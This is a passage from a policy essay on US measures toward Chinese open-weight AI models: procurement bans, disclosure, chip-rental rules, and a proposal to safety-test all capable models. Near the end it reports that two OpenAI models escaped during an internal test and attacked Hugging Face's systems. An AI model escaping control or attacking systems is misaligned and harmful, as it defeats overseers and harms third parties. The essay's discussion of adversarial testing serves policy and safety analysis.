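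*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes two other proposals in Congress, both concerning what the government itself buys. The China FIREWALL Act, which two members of the House introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill, which the Armed Services Committee approved in June, would make the Defense Department ban models from ten named Chinese companies, along with models substantially derived from them by fine-tuning, distillation or merging. Both proposals would probably cover Composer 2.5, which Cursor built on Kimi K2.5.

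In November the administration again considered requiring disclosure. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a plan to make companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models. A federal website had also used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

| Measure | Position in late November 2026 |
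|---|---|
| General ban on business use of Chinese open-weight models | Considered, not adopted |
| Sanctions or Entity List action over distillation | Considered, not adopted |
| Ban on cloud companies' dealings with the developers | Considered, not adopted |
| Warning from security agencies | Issued in September, accusing six companies of distillation |
| Ban on use by federal agencies | Bill introduced, not law |
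| Ban on use by the Defense Department | In the Senate's defence bill, not law |
| Compulsory disclosure by companies | Under discussion |
| Tighter rules on renting American chips remotely | In force from 16 November |

The last measure applies to training rather than release. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies from China and several other countries must now identify who is using their chips.

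The blacklist might have had less effect than either side supposed. A source told Axios that listing Chinese labs would effectively cut off American access to their models. But Z.ai has been on the Entity List since January 2025, under its older name Zhipu, and Hugging Face, an American company, still used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack on its systems. The list mainly restricts what others may supply to a company. It can make a commercial deal with Moonshot very awkward, but people keep the copies of public model weights they have already downloaded.

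Bans on government purchases are easier to enforce because an agency can require its suppliers to declare which models they use, but a supplier may not know. The House committees note that people can adapt, rename and pass on a model without disclosing its origin. Composer 2's base model was undisclosed until an outsider identified it from network traffic.

### One test for every strong model

Most of these proposals depend on where a developer is based. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues instead for releasing a model openly only when there is credible evidence that people can manage its risks. It points out that one company can now freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Anthropic wants governments to require testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, covering hacking, biology and alignment, with an exemption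 for weaker models from start-ups and universities.

The test would have to differ somewhat between closed and open-weight models. A closed model's safeguards stay in place after launch, so testers can reasonably leave them on. With an open-weight model, testers would have to remove the safeguards and retrain the model for harmful tasks, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, because someone else will do so after release. An open-weight model could therefore fail where an equally capable closed one passed. That would be fair if the closed model's safeguards held, so testers would need to attack those as well.

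Testing costs burden small developers most. A thorough test costing $2 million would equal about 0.04% of what Anthropic spent on R&D computing in six months, but 7% of the estimated cost of Z.ai's final training runs over a year. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls an exemption based on capability the right structure, but says AI labs shouldn't set the thresholds alone. A threshold based on computing would be cheap to apply, but it would miss more strong models as better methods reduce the computing they need. It seems better to start with a short test and give the expensive one only to models that do well on it.

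Even with an exemption, the rules could protect the companies that are already ahead. In July, David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors. Washington's voluntary framework could favour the leading labs even if nobody intends it to. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the thresholds and the list of trusted partners are unknown to the public and much of the industry. Small labs can't prepare for a test if they aren't allowed to know what it requires. Some of the hacking questions may have to stay secret, but the government could publish the pass mark, the fees and the time limit for a decision.

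Mishcon de Reya uses the July attack on Hugging Face to raise a different difficulty. The attackers were two OpenAI models that escaped during an internal test, with some of their safeguards deliberately reduced. A test before release would have come too late to prevent the attack, so a rule meant to cover the most dangerous models would also have to apply to a lab's internal use.

Enforcement abroad is the hardest part. The American framework relies on companies wanting the government's goodwill, and *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source as saying that "China doesn't care about that." The United States could forbid its cloud companies and Hugging Face from hosting an untested model. That would keep the model from most ordinary customers, but an attacker could still download it elsewhere. If American law delayed the release of a domestic model by six months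 and Chinese developers published an equally capable one after four, the last two months of delay would not keep that capability from attackers.

Anthropic accepts that testing has to be global to be effective, and that the Chinese government would therefore have to agree to it. Amodei thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because China would suffer from an engineered pandemic too. That seems plausible, but a treaty on hacking would be harder to reach, since the US and Chinese governments hack each other and neither would want to show the other what its best models can do.
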